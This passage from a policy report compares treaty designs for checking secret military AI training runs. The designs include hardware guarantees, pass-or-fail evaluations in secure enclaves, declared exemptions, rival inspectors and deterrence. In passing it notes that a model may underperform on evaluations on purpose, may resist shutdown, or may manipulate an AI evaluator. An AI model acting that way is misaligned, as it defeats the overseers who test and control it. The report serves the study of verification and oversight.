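A verifier could also repeat some of the training. The ministry would keep a log of its data, its settings and the copies of the model saved during training. The verifier would pick a few stretches at random, repeat the steps from one saved copy and check whether they produced the next copy. This takes a small fraction of the original run's computing power, and the verifier could also confirm what kind of model the ministry had trained and what data it had used.

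Training work has to be repeated in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". They compare the code's sensitivity to that of nuclear weapons' locations. The Pentagon's plan to train models on classified material would make checking even harder, because the training data would consist of intelligence reports.

Re-running also can't show that the ministry did nothing else with its chips. For that, the verifier has to show that the declared work used up the chips' time. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, and Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run declared as 10²⁵ operations that took 1.5 × 10²⁵. At the same ratio, the ministry's chips would perform almost 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations more than it declared. A second run above the threshold could be hidden among those extra operations, so inspectors would have to work out whether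 they were repeats.

### Yes-or-no answers

Nuclear inspectors once had a similar problem when they needed to confirm what was in a container without learning its details. In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative to let the agency verify that plutonium from dismantled warheads stayed out of new ones. IAEA inspectors come from many countries, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the nuclear-weapon states to help others make bombs, so inspectors could not see measurements that revealed a warhead's design.

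The partners' answer was an information barrier. A sealed container went into a shielded enclosure, where detectors measured its radiation. A computer inside the enclosure compared the results with agreed limits to check whether the container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether there was more than a minimum amount. Inspectors saw only a green or red light for each question.

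Engineers built and demonstrated prototypes, and in 2002 the partners declared the technical work finished. Neither government put the system into use, partly because the equipment was hard to trust. The host feared that a device built by outsiders might contain a hidden transmitter, and the inspectors feared that one built by the host might show green whatever was inside. The host was also reluctant to let the inspectors take the machine away for examination after a measurement.

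Hardware-enabled guarantees would put a similar barrier beside each AI chip. A secure processor, sealed in an enclosure that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it, would check the chip's work and report only whether the work followed the rules. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers how rival states could trust such a device. The states could design it together and justify every choice to one another. If they couldn't cooperate that closely, each bloc could supply its own processor, and the device would lock if the two processors gave different results.

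Aarne and Petrie would also have independent examiners test a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If somebody had tampered with 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one. With 5,000, the number the ministry hid, the chance is over 99%, so sampling is a good defence against a large secret run. It is a poor defence against theft, because stealing a finished model might take only one compromised device, which the sample would miss 99.9% of the time.

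### Judging whether the model is safe

If all these methods worked, an outside body could be fairly sure that the ministry had trained one model with about 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations. It still wouldn't know whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon or would resist being shut down. Assessing these risks is the weakest part of any check on a classified run, and secrecy is only one reason. The Trilateral Initiative could report its result with a green light because physicists agree on what makes plutonium weapons-grade. AI has no agreed test of that kind, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) also notes.

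Even open evaluations are uncertain. Scher and Thiergart warn that evaluators may fail to draw out everything a model can do, and that the developer, or the model itself, may underperform on purpose. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most outside evaluators can only send a company's model questions and read the answers. They might not have even this much access to a classified model.

One option is a team of evaluators with security clearances, some from the home country and some from abroad. They could work at the ministry's site under agreed limits on outside contact, and report their conclusions without the evidence. Close allies might accept this, since the United States and Britain have shared nuclear weapon designs under a 1958 agreement. Rivals probably wouldn't, because the US government would assume that a Chinese evaluator would tell Beijing what the model could do, and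 Beijing would have little reason to believe a team of only Americans and Britons. The host government would also decide who got a clearance, as it does for its own regulator's staff.

Another option is to let only a pass or fail result leave the facility. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) suggests how this could work. The researchers tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on secret questions from MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks. They used a secure enclave, which encrypts data in the computer's memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The evaluators never saw the model's weights, Google never saw the questions, and only overall scores came out.

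The enclave protects both sides unless the owner of the computer and the chip manufacturer work together. Google owned the model and ran the cloud service, so the evaluators relied on the chip manufacturers. A ministry with its own data centre would be in Google's position, and it might also have legal power over the manufacturer. If the Pentagon tested its model on American chips, a Chinese evaluator would have to trust that the US government had not pressed the chip company for help. Trask and colleagues tested one of Google's smaller models on a single H100, whereas a frontier model needs many chips.

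A pass-or-fail result also has limits that better hardware wouldn't remove. The governments would have to agree on the questions and the pass mark beforehand. If the ministry knew the questions, it could train the model to pass, but if it didn't, it would have to accept a verdict it couldn't examine. Questions about biological weapons may also be secret, because they show what the evaluators know. Repeated tests would leak information too, since 20 yes-or-no answers can distinguish between about a million possibilities. The ministry would therefore want a strict limit on the number of tests.

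Still, a crude test might be worth having. In the earlier example with a weak national key, adding an international check that caught only 30% of dangerous runs reduced the chance of missing one from 0.95 to about 0.67.

Scher and Thiergart also suggest that governments could build an AI evaluator together. It could examine the model, including its code and weights, as closely as a human expert could, and output only a conclusion. Both sides would then delete the evaluator, whereas a human inspector would remember what they saw. But the governments would first have to trust the evaluator, which is a smaller version of the original problem, and the ministry's staff or model might manipulate it.

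Where a ministry trains a company's model further on secret data, outsiders could test the company's version beforehand. This is possible now and exposes no military secrets. But the result soon becomes unreliable, because later training can change the model's behaviour a great deal, as the experiment with ten training examples showed. Outsiders could ask the ministry to compare hashes of the weights to prove that it uses the model they tested, but a model with new military training would fail that comparison because training changes the weights.

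Finally, outsiders could examine how the ministry stores and controls the model instead of the model itself, as Britain's civilian regulator does at the warhead factories. Managed access would let them check the network's isolation, the protection of the weights and the shutdown procedure. These checks would reduce the risk of theft. But they would protect much less once the ministry connected the model to other systems, and not at all against harm the ministry deliberately caused with the model.

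## Ways to cover state-run projects, compared

Some governments would refuse any outside check on a military model, even one limited to its storage and shutdown controls. A treaty covering state-run projects would need their signatures, so its drafters would have to address their reasons for wanting an exemption.

### The case for an exemption

A defence minister would probably object first to the inspectors, because an international agency recruits from many countries and some of its staff may pass what they learn to their own intelligence services. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. Iraq had hidden weapons programmes from the inspectors, but it had also for years accused them of spying, with good reason.

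Secrecy also matters more for a model than for most weapons. Tanks are still useful when the enemy knows how many there are, but a model that finds flaws in the enemy's software loses much of its value once the enemy knows which flaws it can find and fixes them. Even if an application gave only the size and date of a training run, a rival would learn when to expect a new model. A rival with a seat on the reviewing body could also keep asking for documents and use the delay to catch up.

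Finally, the minister would say that the great powers won't join a treaty without an exemption. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which makes an exception for the five nuclear-weapon states, soon came into force, while the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has no such exception, still has not. On this view, a treaty that covers all companies but exempts armies does more good than one with no exemptions that the United States and China don't join.

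The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best counterexample, since it has no exemption for armed forces and all five nuclear-weapon states joined. But those governments had already decided they could do without chemical weapons, and none of them has decided that about AI.

### What Washington and Beijing say

The American government presents AI as a race that it is winning and must keep winning. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in talks with China, announced on 20 November 2026 that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he said the agreement would not affect competition between the two countries. He also said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against Chinese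 models used in cyberattacks.

Trump told reporters the same day that the two leaders had agreed on "joint guardrails", but also that "whoever wins SI [superintelligence] wins", according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026), a report for The Epoch Times. He has said that he and Xi both want moderate safety rules, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* also quotes him opposing "any form of globalist regulation". He would very likely describe an international veto over a Pentagon training run that way.

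China's public position sounds friendlier to international rules. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesperson says the UN should be the main channel for governing AI and that China will keep talking to Washington. Xi told Trump in November that their countries should keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). However, the UN's AI bodies don't cover military matters, so a government can favor the UN channel without accepting any limits on its military's training runs.

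The two countries held their first AI dialogue in September, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led it. Later that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two announcements, which are nearly identical except for the name they give the technology. Bessent said in a November speech that he also expects the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet.

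The next round was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, but it is unclear whether it took place. VOA reports that no written statement from the summit includes the understanding on human control of military decisions. That understanding concerns how armies use finished models, so either government could secretly train a model of any size without breaking it. Economic officials lead the dialogue, and they probably have little say over a defence ministry's data centre.

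None of these statements mentions approval of training runs, so neither government has had to ask for an exemption. Judging by the rest of the statements, both would ask for one if approval were required.

### Whether it matters who trains the model

The main objection to every exemption is that a model's dangers don't depend on who trains it. Defenders can reply that governments control some of these dangers better than companies. Belfield expects a national project to be more secure than a private one, because a state can impose strict vetting, physical protection and cybersecurity. He cites a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. When he wrote in 2024, no AI company met the third level, at which a developer could probably stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees. A ministry's model also has no public users, so a stranger can't ask it for help with a pathogen.

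This is a good reply about theft and misuse by the public. It doesn't address the risk that the model behaves in ways its developers can't control, and a military customer may raise that risk by asking for a model that rarely refuses orders. Belfield also ranks national projects as worse than private and allied ones on the danger of misuse, since a government could use the model against its own citizens.

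An exemption is easier to justify for some parts of a review than for others. A state has a fair claim to keep its model's purpose and training data secret, but a much weaker claim to stop outsiders from checking that the model is contained and that somebody can shut it down.

### Rules for civilian AI only

The simplest design leaves out armed forces. The 2023 proposal by Trager, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues for certifying national regulatory systems covers only civilian AI. Member states would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling advanced chips to those countries. The proposal is partly modeled on the UN agencies for aviation and shipping, which also set civilian standards and leave enforcement to governments.

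This design requires little of a great power. The government accepts outside scrutiny of its civilian regulator, keeps access to foreign markets and makes no commitments about its military. The ministry with 100,000 chips would train its model without applying to anyone for approval.

MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, excludes warships but requires each government to make its warships follow the rules as far as is reasonable and practicable. A similar clause in an AI treaty would be a small improvement, committing the ministry to test and contain its model roughly as a company must. Nobody abroad could check compliance, but officials inside the ministry could cite the duty when arguing for more caution.

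The design fails when a contractor or the tax office brings an exempt model into civilian use. The import ban gives other countries some leverage here, because they could refuse goods that a contractor designed with an exempt model. But they would first have to find out that the contractor had used one.

### No exemption for anyone

Two published drafts cover militaries as well as companies. Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would require every member to prohibit the "civilian or military" development, possession and use of AI systems above 10²⁴ operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, sets the same limit and would have each government promise not to conduct larger training runs or let anyone in its territory conduct them.

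The ministry's planned run would use 270 times the limit of 10²⁴ operations, which its 100,000 chips would reach in about eight hours. The institute's draft also limits further training of an existing model to 10²³ operations, so a military version that took another 10²⁴ would use ten times the allowed amount.

Even a much smaller military run would need approval. For any run above 10²² operations, the state must report the training code and data beforehand and give an international technical body supervised access to them. If the ministry wanted to train on intelligence reports, foreign officials could ask to read them. The body could refuse the run if it didn't get enough access.

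Article VII lets the technical body monitor chips with more automation and less physical access for foreign inspectors at military data centres and other sites that are sensitive for national security. The commentary acknowledges that armies and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all, but still requires someone to verify that their sites aren't doing dangerous AI work. Article IV, on approving runs, has no equivalent concession for these sites.

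A government could seek permission for a larger run under another clause, which allows exceptions for activities the technical body's director considers safe, such as medical technology. But the United States and China could each veto an exception, so either would need its rival's agreement for a military project.

The vetoes are a concession to the United States and China. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It, had a council of 15 countries that took most decisions by majority, so either power could have lost a vote. It also counted 30 days of silence from the agency as approval, unless the agency gave notice that it needed longer. The later draft suits the two powers better but gives other governments less reason to join.

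Of the designs compared here, only these drafts would hold the ministry to exactly the same rules as a company. They would also require the most from the governments whose consent they need. The institute says the political will doesn't exist, and it lists the loss of the American lead and the leaking of sensitive information among the drawbacks. Its strongest argument for acting soon is that large secret government facilities probably don't exist yet, and once they do, every government will have to wonder how many its rivals have hidden.

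### A declared, counted and temporary exemption

A treaty could instead let the ministry train its model in secret but attach conditions like those for submarine fuel. This design is an inference from Article 14 and has no known proponent. Its main terms might read:

1. Declaration. Before an exempt run starts, the state tells the international agency where the data centre is, how many chips it will use and for how long. It pledges to use the model only for defence. It doesn't have to describe the training data or the model's purpose.
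2. Ceiling. An exempt run may not be larger than the largest run that has already received both approvals. The ceiling falls to a third of its value with each year since that run.
3. Expiry. An exemption covers one run and the model it produces, and ends after two years unless the head of government signs a published renewal.
4. Running total. Every three months, the state reports the chip-hours it has spent on all exempt training, including further training of existing models. The yearly total may not exceed the ceiling.
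5. Review before civilian use. No civilian body may use an exempt model, or a model trained on its outputs, until the national and international key-holders have reviewed it and counted all its past training.

As with submarine fuel, the agency would have to agree to the procedures but could not object to the military purpose. It should also have to answer by a deadline, because otherwise a rival on its board could delay the run indefinitely.

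The ceiling does the most for safety, because it stops a government from being the first to train at a new scale in secret. It has to fall over time because algorithms improve. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute uses an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given capability drops threefold each year. Suppose the ceiling starts at 10²⁷ operations, the size of the largest approved run. The ministry's run of 2.7 × 10²⁶ would be well under the ceiling at first and narrowly under it a year later, when the ceiling would be 3.3 × 10²⁶. After two years the ceiling would be 1.1 × 10²⁶, and the run would be too large unless somebody had received approval for a bigger one in the meantime.

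Counting in chip-hours protects the ministry's secrets, because the agency needs only the number of chips and the time:

100,000 chips × 24 hours × 90 days = 216 million chip-hours

At 35% of the chips' peak speed, that is 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations. But the ministry could claim that its chips were slower than they were, so the agency should convert chip-hours at a high fixed rate, such as 50% of peak. The ministry's run would then count as 3.9 × 10²⁶ operations and would exceed the ceiling after one year. The yearly limit prevents a state from splitting a big project into several runs, but it doesn't cover undeclared chips.

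An expiring exemption works less well for a model than for uranium, because submarine fuel physically goes back to the inspectors, while a ministry could say it had deleted its model and keep a copy. The expiry date would mainly force a named politician to renew the exemption in public, as American presidents had to do for the secret air base at Groom Lake. That would be useful, but it wouldn't stop anyone from keeping a dangerous model.

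The review before civilian use depends on honest records, because a state-run project could distill its model into a smaller one for the tax office, and the smaller model's history could look entirely civilian. Investigators could ask where the training data came from but might get no answer.

The largest gap is that nobody outside the government judges whether an exempt model is safe. The 0.95 chance of missing a dangerous state-run project, from the earlier illustration, would still apply to every run under the ceiling. Inspecting the data centre's containment and shutdown controls would reduce the danger without exposing what the model is for, so a sensible treaty would add such inspections. Even without inspections, other governments would learn how many exempt runs there were and roughly how large they were. They would not learn this under any defence exemption now in force for AI.

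### A voluntary list of data centres

Governments could also offer a list of data centres that the agency may inspect, as the five nuclear-weapon states do with civil nuclear sites. Like the previous design, this one is inferred from nuclear practice, and no one is known to have proposed it for state-run AI projects.

The ministry would leave its military site off the list, or remove it before the run started, so other governments would learn nothing from the inspections about the model that worried them.

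The Machine Intelligence Research Institute rejects a related idea, in which owners voluntarily submit their chips for monitoring, because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. That is a fair objection to replacing a treaty with a list, but it is less convincing if the list is a first step, since two governments that don't trust each other need somewhere to try out chip counts and power meters before they rely on them. Washington and Beijing could each offer one civilian data centre without passing a law or revealing any military work.

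A permanent list like India's would be firmer, but the ministry could still train its model at a site that was never on it.

### Inspection by a rival state

The home regulator answers to the same government as the ministry, but an inspector from a rival state does not. If an American ministry needed a Chinese inspector's consent, the president could expel the inspector but could not appoint a more compliant replacement.

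In the earlier illustration, a dangerous run had a 0.38 probability of getting past both a weak home regulator and a working international key. If a rival's inspector replaced the regulator and stopped 60% of dangerous runs, that probability would fall to 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, the same as for a private company.

The institute's draft comes closest to this design. Inspectors from the United States and China must be present at the training site, and each must approve in writing any run above 10²² operations. The arrangement is reciprocal only between those two countries. A French ministry, for example, would need both inspectors' consent, but France would have no inspector in either country.

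Rivals have monitored each other's arms factories before. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could monitor the gates of a former missile plant in the other's country for up to thirteen years. They could weigh the larger vehicles that left and x-ray some of them, but they couldn't enter the plant. A veto over what the other side may build would go much further, because these inspectors had no power to stop production.

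The veto is the main weakness, because a rival's reasons for refusing may have nothing to do with safety. China would gain from blocking a Pentagon model whether or not it was dangerous, and the Pentagon knows that. The two governments might block all of each other's military runs, which some advocates of a halt would welcome. Or they might trade approvals and stop looking at the risks. A treaty could limit this by letting inspectors object only on listed grounds, such as missing shutdown controls, and by sending disputed cases to technical experts.

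A rival would also learn a great deal from the code and data. Belfield describes chips that start work only after several parties have cryptographically approved the job. These could enforce a rival's refusal without an inspector on site, but the rival would still need to see enough of the job to judge it.

### One shared project

Several proposals would have governments train frontier models together instead of checking one another's projects. In 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a multinational consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, with its members enforcing a ban on everyone else. The ministry would have to give up its training run and rely on the consortium's model.

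Miotti's draft treaty contains a version of the same idea. Its cap on training binds every state, but Article VI also makes the new international agency responsible for researching highly powerful AI. The agency adjusts the cap, which may end once the agency has compelling evidence that it can build such systems safely. The draft doesn't specify whether the agency's research may include training runs above the cap, or who would inspect the agency if it did.

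A treaty that bans state-run projects could in this way create an exempt project of its own. The agency would set the limit, do the research and judge its own evidence, a conflict of roles like the US Atomic Energy Commission's. Staff from rival governments would watch one another, a safeguard that a ministry lacks, but they would also share an interest in finishing the model.

Concentrating the work does reduce the number of dangerous runs, though perhaps by less than it seems. In the earlier illustration, 20 runs a year with two working keys let through 0.032 dangerous ones. Suppose a consortium makes only four runs a year, of which one in a hundred is dangerous, and its internal reviewers are as weak as a captured national regulator:

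4 × 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.038

Four poorly checked runs would then be slightly more dangerous than 20 well-checked ones. The obvious remedy is to separate the consortium from the agency that approves its runs, so that the consortium has to apply for approval like anyone else.

Belfield's allied public-private partnership is less ambitious. The United States would train frontier models jointly with allied democracies and the leading companies. The partnership would be modelled on the F-35 fighter programme, in which partner countries contribute different amounts and get different levels of access. Allies would share the cost and contribute resources the United States lacks, such as Dutch chip-making machines and Taiwanese chip factories. Belfield considers a joint project with China "neither feasible nor desirable", mainly because of espionage. Rival countries cooperate at CERN, the European physics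 laboratory, but its research has little military use.

Belfield compares private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. He ranks the allied project first on five of them, including legitimacy, safety and peacefulness, and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, and the one on peacefulness is the hardest to accept. He claims that the allied project would have the advantage of a clear lead over rivals such as a Chinese state-run project. The Chinese government would see it as a larger American project with more money and better chips.

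An international key would therefore matter more for the allied project than for one run by a single ministry. Belfield proposes a separate international agency to monitor frontier AI, but the project's members would probably have the most influence over it. His plan also leaves agreements with adversaries until the final phase, after the partnership has absorbed the remaining projects, and by then China would have had years to build its own project.

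Each partner's army would also want to train its copy of the shared model on its own classified data. That might take 10²⁴ operations in a national data centre, and the partners would have to decide again whether the training needed approval.

### Deterrence without approval

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) was written by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer. They assume that states will threaten one another's AI projects whether or not a treaty exists. They argue that if one state made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps with strikes on data centres. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and think it already describes the position of the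 major powers.

No government would have to open a site, submit a file or give up a project. The threat also applies to state-run projects, which rivals would fear most. It applies without anyone having to decide whether a run is military, so a defence exemption would not protect any project.

But deterrence has no procedure for approving a safe run or stopping a moderately dangerous one. The imaginary ministry's run is well short of the frontier, so foreign governments would have little reason to attack it. The run could still produce a model that someone steals or that its developers can't control. Smaller projects are even harder to deter, because rivals might never find 5,000 hidden chips.

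Carrying out the threat is also dangerous. Nuclear deterrence depends on an attack that everyone would recognise, but a rival would have to guess from satellite images and stolen documents whether a data centre was being used to seek dominance or to run a weather model. A wrong guess could start a war over a harmless project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to agree on which projects are acceptable and to make sabotage more predictable. They also suggest that AI systems might one day inspect data centres without revealing secrets. These ideas are sensible, but adopting more of them would bring governments closer to the inspection regime that deterrence was meant to replace.

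Deterrence could also support a treaty. The institute's draft ultimately relies on members to disrupt a project that breaks the rules, and it predicts that large, declared data centres would be easier to disable. A ministry deciding whether to ignore an agency's refusal would have to consider the risk of disruption, which is a stronger deterrent than a fine from its own treasury.

### The designs side by side

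The ratings below are judgements based on the two governments' statements and the evidence on verification, and "join" refers to the United States and China. Under the designs they would most easily accept, outsiders would learn almost nothing about the ministry's run. Only the declared exemption would let outsiders learn the size of a secret run without the state having to reveal its code or data.

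| Design | Coverage of the ministry's run | Secrecy cost | Verifiability | Likelihood that major powers would join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for civilian AI only | None until a civilian body uses the model | Very low | Good for companies, none for the ministry | Moderate |
| No exemption for anyone | Full: the run is banned | Very high | Good for large sites, poor for small hidden ones | Very low |
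| Declared, counted and temporary exemption | Size and timing, but not the model's safety | Moderate: chip numbers and location | Fair for declared chips, poor for later use of the model | Low, but better than for a full ban |
| Voluntary list of data centres | None unless the state lists the site | Very low | Good at listed sites, none elsewhere | High |
| Inspection by a rival state | Full, if the inspector can refuse the run | Very high | Good for declared runs | Very low |
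| One shared project | The ministry gives up its run, or trains its own copy of the shared model | High among members | Good only if outsiders inspect the project | Very low for a global project, moderate for the United States and its allies |
| Deterrence without approval | Only if rivals see the run as a serious threat | None by agreement, but more spying | Poor | No agreement to join |
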